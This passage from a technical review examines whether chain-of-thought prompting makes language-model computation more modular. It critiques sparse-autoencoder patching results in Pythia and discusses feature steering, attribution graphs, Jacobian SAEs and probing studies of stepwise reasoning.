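Each mean covers 50 features. The difference in the larger model is unlikely to be chance, but both of its means are close to zero. A correlation of 0.056 accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation (0.056 squared), so the typical CoT feature was almost as hard to describe as the typical direct one. Chen and colleagues report that some CoT features scored around 0.6. Five features at 0.6 would give a mean of 0.06 even if the other 45 averaged zero. The result may therefore reflect a handful of readable features with CoT prompting rather than a general gain in interpretability.

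Those readable features may have nothing to do with solving problems. The CoT texts repeat the same three examples thousands of times, and a feature that responds to a recurring phrase in them would be easy to describe. Chen is also cautious about the scores and calls the descriptions plausible narratives, because nobody tested whether the features affect the answer as the descriptions suggest.

The comparison also depends on how well each SAE trained. According to the thesis, the team ran both prompts on the full training set and extracted features from the final-token activation. GSM8K has fewer than 9,000 problems. If each problem supplied one activation vector, even the smaller dictionary for Pythia-2.8B had more features than training vectors. An SAE with so few vectors can reduce its loss by devoting features to single problems, and we would learn little from those features about how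 the model represents problems in general. The team may have trained the SAEs on more tokens than it used for patching, but this is unclear from the description.

### Copying features from one run to the other

The patching experiment is the most relevant part of the study, because it intervenes in the computation instead of only describing it. For each problem, the team picked the K SAE features whose strengths differed most between the two runs, copied their CoT values into the direct run and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer:

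$$\Delta \log P = \log P_{\text{patched}}(\text{answer}) - \log P_{\text{baseline}}(\text{answer})$$

Chen and colleagues used up to 1,000 pairs of runs for each condition. In Pythia-2.8B, copying features from the chain-of-thought run into the direct run usually made the correct answer more likely. They report that with the smaller dictionary, the gain was over 2.5 with two copied features and fell slowly to about 1.8 as the number of copied features rose to 128. With the larger dictionary, the gain was above 3.2 with two features and levelled off at about 2.4.

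If these are natural logarithms, as is standard, a gain of 2.5 multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 12, and 3.2 multiplies it by about 25. The answer can still be very unlikely after such a gain, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.12% would be a gain of 2.5. The team doesn't give the probabilities before and after, or the share of problems that either model solves under either prompt. Wei and colleagues saw CoT prompting begin to help only in models with about 35 times as many parameters as Pythia-2.8B, which quite possibly gets few of these problems right with either prompt. If so, the experiment mostly compares failed attempts, and a change in the model's activations is weak evidence about how successful reasoning is organised.

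The log-probability of the correct answer can also rise without any improvement in reasoning. The CoT prompt includes three problems with numerical solutions and perhaps ends with "A:", so by the final token the context already makes a numerical answer likely. A patch that carried over only this general prediction would make many numbers more likely, including the correct one. In the apple problem, the log-probability of 9 would go up, but so might those of 8 and 27. Measuring some wrong answers as well would have revealed this, but the team doesn't report doing so. Because layer 2 is so early, the gain seems more likely to come from a general prediction of this kind than from an early start on the arithmetic.

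*Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that features chosen by how much their activations differ may respond to the wording of reasoning text instead of the reasoning.

### Do the two runs share a dictionary?

The swap is valid only if a feature number refers to the same feature in both runs. But Chen and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each prompt, and nothing in the training makes two such SAEs number their features the same way. Feature 7 might respond to prices in one and to question marks in the other.

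Take the earlier toy dictionary, with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that it belongs to the direct run. The CoT run's SAE has learned the same three directions, but has $(0.6, 0.8)$ first. A CoT activation of $(3, 4)$ then has coefficients $(5, 0, 0)$, and a direct activation of $(2, 1)$ has coefficients $(0, 0, 2)$. The largest difference is in the first coefficient, so the experimenter copies the 5 across and decodes with the direct dictionary:

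$$5\,(1, 0) + 2\,(0.6, 0.8) = (6.2, 1.6)$$

With matching dictionaries, the patch would have produced $(3, 4)$, the CoT activation. Here it produces a vector whose direction appeared in neither run. The ranking is also meaningless because it is based on differences between the strengths of unrelated features.

The team may have avoided this by using one SAE to encode both runs. The paper refers to "the SAE encoder" in the singular when describing patching, and Chen decodes through a single matrix in the thesis. With one SAE, the swap would be coherent, but the SAE would have to encode activations from a prompt it wasn't trained on and would probably reconstruct them less well. Neither document states which SAE did the encoding.

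### What counts as the baseline?

The SAE's reconstruction error changes the vector even when no feature is swapped, and a perfect match between dictionaries would not remove it. If the baseline is the ordinary direct run, ΔlogP includes the effect of this error as well as the effect of the swap, but the error cancels out if the baseline run also went through the SAE. Chen defines the baseline only as the log-probability before patching, which could mean either.

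The shape of the curve gives some reason to suspect that the gain comes from the SAE's reconstruction rather than from the swapped features. Most of the gain is already present with two features swapped, and swapping more reduces it. A fixed effect from the reconstruction would look similar, because it would appear as soon as the SAE was used, whichever features were swapped. Measuring the gain at K = 0, with the SAE in place and no features swapped, would separate the two effects, but the preprint's curves start at K = 2, and the values of K listed in the published paper start at 1.

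However, copying features from the direct run into the CoT run had little effect in Pythia-2.8B, even though reconstruction error should be present in that direction too. The error could matter less there because the two runs have different activations, but the difference between the two directions is still some evidence that the effect comes from something specific to the CoT features.

The strength of the asymmetry depends on a confusing passage about the larger dictionary. Chen and colleagues describe the curve for copying direct features into the CoT run as gradually rising, and conclude that the patch worsens the CoT run's performance. But on their measure, a rising curve means that the correct answer is becoming more likely. Either the description has the sign wrong or direct features also help the CoT run.

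### Why did random features do better?

To check whether the top-ranked features were special, Chen and colleagues also swapped K randomly chosen features. In Pythia-2.8B, the random features often raised the log-probability more than the top-ranked ones. To illustrate this, they write that the model's confidence in correct answers "improves from 1.2 to 4.3".

The sentence gives no unit for these figures. They are most likely gains in log-probability, because probabilities never exceed 1 and log-probabilities are never positive. In the results section, the sentence seems to compare top-ranked features (1.2) with random ones (4.3), but the gains the team reports for top-ranked features in Pythia-2.8B run from about 1.8 to 3.2, which excludes 1.2. In the abstract, the same sentence follows the claim about modularity, so a reader could easily take it to mean that CoT prompting itself raised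 the model's confidence from 1.2 to 4.3, which nothing in the results supports.

How to interpret the control depends on where the random features came from, which the paper describes in two ways. According to the experimental setup, the team drew them evenly from the full dictionary, but in the results they are described as random "CoT-activated features".

If the draws came from the full dictionary of 10,240 features, and 100 of those differed between the two runs, a random set of 20 would contain 0.2 of the 100 on average, and about four sets in five would contain none. In most cases the patch would replace zeros with zeros and transfer nothing from the CoT run. If such a patch still raised the log-probability by several points, the cause would have to be the reconstruction error or something else in the procedure, which could also explain the gains from top-ranked features.

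If the team drew only from features that were active in the CoT run, the random patches did carry CoT information. The result would then mean that the information that helps the direct run isn't concentrated in the features that differ most. Chen and colleagues read it this way. They argue that CoT prompting produces "structured sparsity", in which most activations fall close to zero but the useful information is spread over many moderately active features. Random selection can include these features, while ranking by size leaves them out.

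The patch curves are hard to reconcile with this explanation. As K grows, the top-ranked set includes more of the moderately active features. If those features hold much of the useful information, the gain should increase with K, but it fell from over 2.5 to about 1.8 as K rose from 2 to 128. The explanation could still hold if the top-ranked features do harm in combination with the others, but the team reports no test of that.

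The explanation also fits poorly with the claim of modularity. Information spread widely enough for a random sample to capture it is, if anything, a sign of distributed computation. The abstract includes both conclusions, that the computation is more modular and that the useful CoT information is "widely distributed". They don't strictly contradict each other, because a module could consist of hundreds of features, but someone would have to identify those features and show that they belong together.

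### How much sparser was the computation?

The study measures sparsity in the residual stream as the share of values whose size is below a small threshold $\epsilon$, over all $T$ tokens of the prompt and all $d$ numbers at each token:

$$\text{sparsity} = 1 - \frac{1}{Td}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\mathbb{I}\big[\,|x_{t,j}| > \epsilon\,\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues report that both models had sparser activations under the CoT prompt, and that the difference was larger in Pythia-2.8B. They plot the distribution of activations but don't give an average for either prompt in the text.

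A fixed threshold makes the measure sensitive to the overall size of the activations. With a threshold of 0.2, one of the four values 0.15, 0.3, 0.8 and 4 falls below it, so sparsity is 25%. Halving all four values puts two below the threshold and raises sparsity to 50%, although their relative sizes are unchanged. Transformers like Pythia rescale the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a uniform change in size makes little difference to what later layers receive. Dividing each vector by its length before applying the threshold would rule out this effect.

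Chen gives 0.00001 as an example threshold, but few values would be that close to zero. If the 2,560 values for each token in Pythia-2.8B were spread evenly between −1 and 1, an average of about 0.03 values per token would be that close. A difference visible in a plot therefore probably reflects a higher threshold or a general shift towards smaller activations.

Another difficulty is that Chen and colleagues measured sparsity across residual-stream coordinates, which they call neurons. One can rotate the residual stream without changing what the model does. A rotation can turn the vector $(5, 0)$, which has one inactive value out of two, into $(3, 4)$, which has none. The same computation can therefore look sparse or dense depending on the axes, so sparsity in the residual stream is less informative about a model than sparsity among MLP neurons would be.

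In the CoT prompt, the average also includes the tokens of the three worked examples, which would make up about three-quarters of the text by the length estimates above. Each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the activations on the worked examples are the same for every problem. Most of the CoT figure would therefore describe how Pythia processes those three passages, even when averaged over thousands of problems. A fairer comparison would use only the tokens of the current problem, which both prompts contain.

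The team also counted how many of these so-called neurons each SAE feature activates, and found fewer under CoT prompting, with more variation between features in Pythia-2.8B. The idea of structured sparsity comes from this result. The count depends on the axes in the same way, and it compares two separately trained SAEs, so some of the difference may come from the SAEs rather than the model. Chen concedes in the thesis that such counts may not reflect the true complexity of a representation.

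### The smaller model

In Pythia-70M, the patches helped about as often as they hurt. Some changed the log-probability by as much as 30 in either direction, a factor of about ten trillion in probability. Changes that large suggest the patch pushed the model far outside its normal range. As K grew, copying CoT features into the direct run lowered the log-probability by up to about 8 with the smaller dictionary and about 3 with the larger one.

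In their preprint, Chen and colleagues concluded from the two models that there was "a clear scale threshold". In the published abstract, they instead describe "a clear contrast for these two scales". The new wording is better, because two models aren't enough to establish whether there is a threshold or where it lies.

Even the contrast between the two models may not be due to scale. Layer 2 is at least a third of the way through Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, but less than a tenth of the way through Pythia-2.8B, which has 32. A patch there leaves the smaller model only a few layers to compensate for any damage. Swapping 128 features also replaces a larger share of the smaller model's dictionary. At a ratio of 4, that is about 6% of its 2,048 features, compared with about 1% in Pythia-2.8B.

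In the small model with the larger dictionary, Chen and colleagues copied two features from the direct run into the CoT run, and the log-probability of the correct answer rose by about 3. The main effect in Pythia-2.8B was a similar gain, 3.2, from copying features the other way. If that gain shows that CoT features help the large model reason, the small model's gain should show that direct features help it reason. The team instead treats the small model's result as a fragile advantage of the CoT setting. A simpler possible explanation is that this kind of patch can raise an answer's log-probability through effects unrelated to reasoning.

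Activations became sparser under CoT prompting in both models, but explanation scores and patching gains increased only in Pythia-2.8B. Sparsity is therefore a doubtful stand-in for the other changes that the team associates with better-organised computation, since it increased in Pythia-70M without any of them.

### Localisation, specialisation and separability in the study

The random control is the only direct evidence on localisation, and the team interprets it as evidence against localisation because the useful information is spread over many features. It doesn't rule out localisation among other components, because a few attention heads could be responsible for all of those features. The study also didn't measure what share of the effect any group of features accounts for. Calculating that share requires the total effect, which could be measured by swapping the whole dictionary at once,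 but the largest swap was 256 features out of at least 10,240. Showing that CoT prompting increases localisation would require that share for both prompts.

The team measured only one outcome for each patch, the log-probability of the final answer, so they didn't test specialisation, which would mean checking whether a set of features matters for one subtask but not another. If swapping 20 features makes 9 more likely in the apple problem, those features might help the model find the 23 in the text, subtract, add, or just predict a number.

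The experiment came closest to testing separability, because swapping features is the right kind of intervention for that. But the study did not swap an individual intermediate result, such as 5 for 3 in the apple problem. It is also unclear whether such a swap would be possible at layer 2, because Pythia-2.8B has not yet written any steps and may not have computed any intermediate result by that layer.

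## Do sparse-autoencoder features pick out the parts that do the reasoning?

The Pythia study picked out SAE features whose strengths differed between a CoT run and a direct run. Two other studies examined features chosen by similar contrasts in newer models, which can solve many of the problems. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, report that strengthening one or a few such features can make a model reason step by step without a CoT prompt. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, applied their hardest test to 248 features and classified none as a genuine reasoning feature. These findings can both be right, because a feature can trigger step-by-step reasoning without carrying out any of the steps.

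### Starting the reasoning with one feature

He and colleagues used six models from three families (Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma), with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models either to answer without explanations (the direct prompt) or to break the question into logical steps (the CoT prompt). Neither prompt contains worked examples.

1. Run 1,000 GSM8K training problems under both prompts, and encode the activations at one middle-to-late layer with the same SAE.
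2. Average each feature's strength at the first generation step under each prompt, and keep the features with the largest differences.
3. Strengthen each of these candidates on its own in direct runs, and keep the ones that consistently help.
4. Fix the choice and test it on new problems.

To strengthen a feature, they add a multiple of its typical size to its value inside the encoder, which can switch on a feature that was inactive. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they add only the resulting difference to the model's activation. The SAE's reconstruction error therefore can't produce the gains, although it might have done so in Pythia-2.8B. They intervene only on the first generated token, and the model writes the rest of its reply normally. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K test problems, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

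| Model | Features steered | Direct | Steered direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5 | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10 | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

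Steering raised accuracy by between 26 and 66 points. It fell short of CoT prompting in five of the six models, by 22 points in the largest Gemma model. With steering, the largest Llama model used about 80% fewer tokens than with CoT prompting and scored 7 points lower. Strengthening random features in the smaller Llama model gave an average accuracy of 26.1%, barely above direct prompting, so the gain depends on which feature one strengthens.

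The same features also raised accuracy in five of the six models on a different kind of problem, putting three objects in order from a set of clues. CoT prompting was still more accurate in four.

On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, CoT prompting scored below direct prompting in all six models, and steering helped little or not at all. He and colleagues conclude that these questions depend only weakly on multi-step reasoning. Another possible explanation is that replies were cut off. The Qwen models' CoT replies averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests that a 512-token limit ended most of them before the answer. When the team tested a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its CoT replies averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and CoT prompting did help (42.9% against 34.3%). The Qwen models' replies on GSM8K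 were also long, so the same limit may have lowered their CoT scores there and made steering look better by comparison.

### Words that accompany reasoning

Ma and colleagues first compared feature activations on 1,000 samples of written reasoning and 1,000 samples of ordinary web text. They cut each sample to 64 tokens and recorded each feature's highest activation in it. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations of model, layer and reasoning dataset.

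For each of these features, they found the tokens that activated it most strongly, inserted a few of them into the web text and measured how much its activation rose. Depending on the configuration, 45% to 90% of the features responded. A feature counted as responding if it showed even a small effect (a d of at least 0.2) under the insertion method that worked best on it. In the 14 configurations from the three main models, 23% to 66% of the features showed a large effect (a d of at least 0.8). Even this lower range is a problem for interpreting such features as signs of reasoning, because inserting the tokens added no reasoning to the web text.

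Features that had not responded went through a harder test. The language model Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detects and wrote passages without reasoning that fitted the guess. It also paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature. A passage without reasoning was a counterexample if it produced at least half of the highest activation seen on the original passages, and a paraphrase was a counterexample if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples. All 248 features failed the test, and many responded to stock openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

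This standard is severe, because ten rounds of deliberate search might turn up exceptions for almost any feature. It is hard to know how a feature that really tracked reasoning would score. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Information about reasoning could be spread over many features, none of which would pass the test on its own.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours cues

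Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this outcome. They model the activation on reasoning text as a fixed cue plus a part that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of the cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector with an average squared length of 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions that are perpendicular to $v_1$ and to one another. They give the SAE a perfect dictionary, with one feature for every direction, and find the coefficients that minimise the reconstruction error plus the L1 penalty. Because the directions are perpendicular, the solution shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

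Suppose $a = b = 1$, the varying part has 100 directions, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue's coefficient falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its energy (its squared size). The varying part is just as strong overall, but its typical coefficient is only 0.1, and the penalty wipes out anything below 0.2. Ma and colleagues prove an upper limit on the share of its energy that survives on average:

$$\text{share} \le \frac{2\,\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

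The function $\phi$ is the standard normal density. In this example, $u$ is 2 and the limit is about 5%. With 400 directions instead of 100, the limit is below 0.01%. The cue remains in either case, so a researcher who looks for features that separate reasoning from other text will find it. A similar limit applies to TopK SAEs.

The argument depends on the assumption that the varying part has no preferred directions. If a language model reasons in a few recurring ways, an SAE could give each way its own direction, and the penalty would not erase them. Ma and colleagues use the theoretical model to motivate their tests rather than to describe how real SAEs train.

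### A switch is not a module

He and colleagues required that strengthening a feature improve the model's answers. Ma and colleagues didn't test most of their candidates this way, but in a small trial they strengthened three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell for two of them and didn't change for the third, and accuracy on GPQA fell for all three. Evidently, a feature can respond to reasoning text without producing reasoning.

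Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a feature for the word "wait" can make a model write "wait", after which it may go back and check its work, even though the feature represents only that word. A similar effect may explain part of He and colleagues' result. Without steering, Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first tokens on a GSM8K problem were mostly numbers and a dollar sign. With steering, the most likely was "Let", which often opens a worked solution. That first word may have been enough to start ordinary CoT. One could check by starting the reply with "Let" without steering, but He and colleagues report no such run.

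They did test whether the feature responds only to the style of reasoning. A prompt that asked the model to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore", without calculating anything, activated the feature less than direct prompting did. Prompts such as "Think carefully before answering" activated it strongly. So the feature doesn't simply detect step-like wording, though it could still signal that the model is about to begin a worked solution.

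The feature's timing also suggests that it acts as a switch. It is most active near the start of the reply and then fades, and strengthening it even slightly later has much less effect. In the apple problem, it would have acted before the model wrote 23 − 20, so something else must do the subtraction. Its strength was also unrelated to whether the answer was right (correlation −0.02 under CoT prompting). He and colleagues therefore describe it as a sign that the model has entered a reasoning mode.

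Strengthening the feature is enough to start step-by-step reasoning, but CoT prompting seems to start it by other means most of the time. Over the first 20 tokens, the feature's peak strength averaged 0.10 under CoT prompting and 0.01 under direct prompting. The standard deviation under CoT prompting was 0.41, four times the average, which suggests that the feature stayed close to zero in most runs. The type of prompt accounted for only about 2% of the variation in the feature's peak strength (a correlation of 0.14, squared).

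This kind of switch mostly fails the criteria for modularity. It is localised, since a single feature changes the model's whole approach. But it helps with both arithmetic and ordering objects, so it isn't specialised for a subtask, and replacing it would not change an intermediate result from 3 to 5. A network that spread its arithmetic across every component could have the same switch.

Another experiment by He and colleagues comes closer to testing the reasoning steps themselves. In Qwen3-4B, they removed the contribution of 25 reasoning-related features throughout the prompt and the reply. Accuracy under CoT prompting fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the ordering problems. The replies stayed about as long as before, so these features must do more than make the model write at length. What they do is unclear, because He and colleagues scored only the final answer.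 Some of the loss may also be general damage to the model, since they report no comparison with 25 random features here and tuned the strength of the suppression separately for each set of problems.

### Measuring connections instead of features

Even a perfect list of reasoning features would not show whether the computation is modular, because modularity depends on how the parts affect one another. Suppose an MLP layer turns four input features into four output features. In the matrices below, each row is an output feature, each column is an input feature, and a 1 means the output depends on the input.

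$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The same eight features could be active in both cases, with the same strengths and descriptions. The matrix on the left separates into two independent halves, and the one on the right forms a single ring. If each is drawn as a graph and split into two equal halves, Q is 0.5 for the left matrix and 0.25 for the right.

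Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, developed a way to measure such a matrix in a language model. They train one SAE on the input to an MLP layer and another on its output. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives between them: its entry $J_{ij}$ is the rate at which output feature $i$ changes as input feature $j$ changes. Training minimises both reconstruction errors and the sizes of these entries:

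$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lVert y - \hat{y}\rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the layer's input and output, up to the scaling of the error terms, and $k$ is the number of features each SAE keeps active per token. With $k = 32$, at most 1,024 entries can be nonzero, which makes the calculation feasible. In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, this training produced far fewer large entries than ordinary SAE training, with only slightly worse reconstruction and about the same interpretability scores.

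A derivative describes only small changes, but the Jacobian also predicted larger ones well. Farnik and colleagues lowered input features, which had a median strength of 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of the pairs, the Jacobian almost exactly predicted how much the output changed.

The Jacobian depends on the activations, so unlike the weights it can differ between a CoT prompt and a direct one. But sparse connections aren't necessarily modular. Both matrices above have eight non-zero entries, and Farnik and colleagues' measure of sparsity would give them the same score. To test for modularity, a researcher would still have to look for groups, for example by calculating Q. The method also covers only one MLP layer at a time and leaves out the attention heads, which carry numbers from one part of the text to another.

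As a control, Farnik and colleagues applied their method to copies of the models with random weights. The Jacobians were much sparser in the trained models, so the sparsity reflects something that training produced. However, they cite a 2025 result by Heap and colleagues, who found that features from ordinary SAEs scored about as well for interpretability on random transformers as on trained ones. Interpretable features, such as those the Pythia study found under CoT prompting, are therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned to compute.

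SAEs also start training from random numbers, so two trained on the same activations may learn different dictionaries. He and colleagues used one SAE for each model, so their results don't show whether the single feature that starts reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B would appear in another SAE. They did check how much the choice of problems matters. The top 25 candidates from GSM8K shared about 4 features with the top 25 from the ordering problems and 5 with the top 25 from GPQA. The lists from the ordering problems and GPQA shared 11. These overlaps are far larger than chance would produce in a dictionary of thousands, but most of the features on each list depended on the problems used to find them.

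### Graphs of single reasoning steps

Attribution graphs trace influences through a whole model. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used them to study whether a model computes correct steps of written reasoning differently from incorrect ones. They replaced each MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B with a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce the layer's output from its input through a few active features. For each step, they then traced which tokens and features influenced the next output and how strongly, producing a graph whose nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs, and whose edges are the influences between them.

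From each graph they calculated three groups of measurements: overall statistics, such as the number of active features and the model's confidence; the strength and influence of individual features; and the graph's topology, including the density of connections and the presence of hubs. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether a step was wrong. Its score, the AUROC, is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen correct one, so random guessing would score 50%.

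| Problems | Best other method | Graph classifier | Graph classifier trained on other problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 58.8% | 75.9% | 45.8% to 61.6% |
| Arithmetic expressions | 76.5% | 92.5% | 55.1% to 69.6% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 44.4% to 57.0% |

When the classifier was trained on one of the other two sets (last column), it lost most of its advantage and sometimes did worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different tasks fail in different ways. The poor transfer could also mean that different tasks use different circuits, or it could arise simply because one set of problems produces bigger graphs than another.

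The result most relevant to modularity is that, on the arithmetic problems, the graphs' topology (their pattern of connections) contributed the least of the three groups of measurements. Leaving it out lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out the strength and influence of individual features lowered it to 88.3%. All of the graphs came from CoT replies, so we can't tell from them whether CoT prompting changes the pattern of connections.

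Zhao and colleagues also corrected a mistake by changing one feature. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph showed a strongly active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set it to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. This feature is in the model's last layer, followed only by the conversion to output scores, so it can influence which token comes next but can't send a product to any later component in the same forward pass. It therefore looks more like a switch for a single operation than part of a multiplication module. Zhao and colleagues report only two such repairs, so it is hard to tell how often they would work.

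### Does a shared hub count against modularity?

Separate parts have to exchange results, possibly through a common space that many of them read from and write to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports evidence of such a space in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that many specialised processors in the brain work in isolation and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts the thoughts a person can describe and control with the brain activity that adjusts posture unnoticed.

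Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal states that a model could put into words. For each layer $\ell$ they calculated how a small change in the residual stream at one token would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

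Multiplying by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the "halfway" direction tends to make the model more likely to say "halfway" at some point, even if not in this text. The word appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it was counting to five, although neither the prompt nor the reply contained it.

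Only a few of these directions are strongly active at a time. They work as a shared space mainly in the middle layers, and they connect with the model's weights more broadly than other directions, as expected of a format that many components use. When this space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning.

A hub lowers Q, the usual structural score. Take the two triangles from earlier and replace the bridge between them with a seventh node connected to all six corners. Q falls from 0.36 to 0.22, even with the hub in one of the triangles' groups, which gives a better score than putting it in its own group. But the triangles may still do separate jobs and communicate only through the hub. That arrangement can be highly modular functionally, because a part that receives only a result from the hub doesn't depend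 on how another part produced it. One could test this in the shared space by replacing 3 with 5 in the apple problem, as in the earlier example. Gurnee and colleagues describe a procedure for this kind of exchange, which swaps the strengths of two words' directions and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

A hub therefore supports modularity only if the parts around it are specialised. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the isolated processors that the brain theory describes, and they note that a transformer has no obviously separable parts for handling input. The components that read from the shared space could each have a distinct job, or all contribute to every step.

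## Does writing the steps down divide the work over time instead?

CoT prompting could improve a model's answers by dividing the work over time, without making any single forward pass more modular or the network's components more specialised. The model would split the problem into pieces, work on them in separate passes and carry the results forward as text. Each pass might then have less to do, even if its computation were as spread out as under direct prompting. Wei and colleagues proposed part of this in 2022, when they suggested that written steps let a model break up a problem and spend more computation on problems that need more steps.

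### A three-step sum

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) uses problems simple enough to follow pass by pass. In one, the model must find A, given that A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C and C = 1 + 2. With direct prompting, it has to answer 6 as soon as it has read the question. It needs C to work out B, and B to work out A, so unless it finds a shortcut, it has to do three additions in a row within a fixed number of layers. With CoT prompting, it writes down the intermediate results. The table shows the passes that do most of the computation and leaves out those that restate an equation or add punctuation.

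| End of the text so far | Next token | What the pass has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C = | 3 | Find the equation for C and add 1 and 2 |
| B = 2 + | 3 | Copy the value of C |
| B = | 5 | Add 2 and 3 |
| A = 1 + | 5 | Copy the value of B |
| A = | 6 | Add 1 and 5 |

No forward pass has to do more than one addition, but this doesn't determine how the network does that addition. It might use five attention heads or all of them.

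A written token carries very little information, at most about 16 bits with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, whereas the residual stream in Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 numbers per token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes CoT as requiring the model to collapse every intermediate step into a token and then read it back as ordinary text.

Attention heads also let later passes read the internal states at earlier tokens, not just the text. But information in those states can only move to higher layers. A head in layer 10 reads each earlier token's residual stream as it enters layer 10, so if the network works out a result in layer 20, later passes can use it only from layer 21 onwards. Writing the result down makes it available to every layer again. If each addition took 12 layers, a 32-layer model could do two in a row without writing anything, but it would have to write down a result before doing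 a third.

### When does the model work out each value?

Kudo and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict each variable's value from the network's internal state. They trained a separate probe for every combination of variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems, then tested each one on 2,000 others with different sums. All the values were single digits. The table gives the best accuracy any probe reached in Qwen2.5-7B on the three-step problems.

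| Variable | Additions needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because a probe can read a digit that the model has already written. The timing is more informative, since accuracy rose only a few tokens before each digit appeared, as expected if the model works out the values as it goes. Eight other models gave similar results on two-step problems. The 50.6% for C suggests that some of the work starts while the model is reading the question. A value could also be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

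The team then used activation patching on two-step problems. They copied internal states from a run on a different problem, kept the written text fixed, and counted how often the model gave the other problem's answer. Copying states from the written reasoning could change the answer, while copying states from the problem statement had little effect. Each written value depended mainly on its own equation or on the most recent equation containing the information it needed. For example, when the model wrote A = 1 + 5, the 5 depended on the earlier line B = 5.

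Each step seems to use the result of the previous one, but the worked examples in the prompt had led the model to copy each equation into its reasoning, which made attending to the problem again largely unnecessary. The experiment changed the states but not the text, so it shows that the answer depends on the states at the written tokens, which may contain more information than the tokens themselves.

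### What happens after a wrong step?

One can test the text itself by putting a mistake in it. Jia and Mu (2026, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*) took problems that a model had solved correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the altered step in the apple problem were 23 − 20 = 7, a model that relied on it would answer 13, and a model that recovered would still answer 9.

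The experiments used GSM8K, the multiple-choice exam questions in MMLU, and the difficult reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). The table gives each model's normal accuracy and how often it reached a wrong answer after the altered step.

| Problems | Gemma-2-9B: accuracy | Gemma-2-9B: wrong after alteration | Llama-3.1-8B: accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B: wrong after alteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
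| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% | 55.3% | 12.4% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% | 40.8% | 62.8% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 40.9% | 40.1% | 65.5% |

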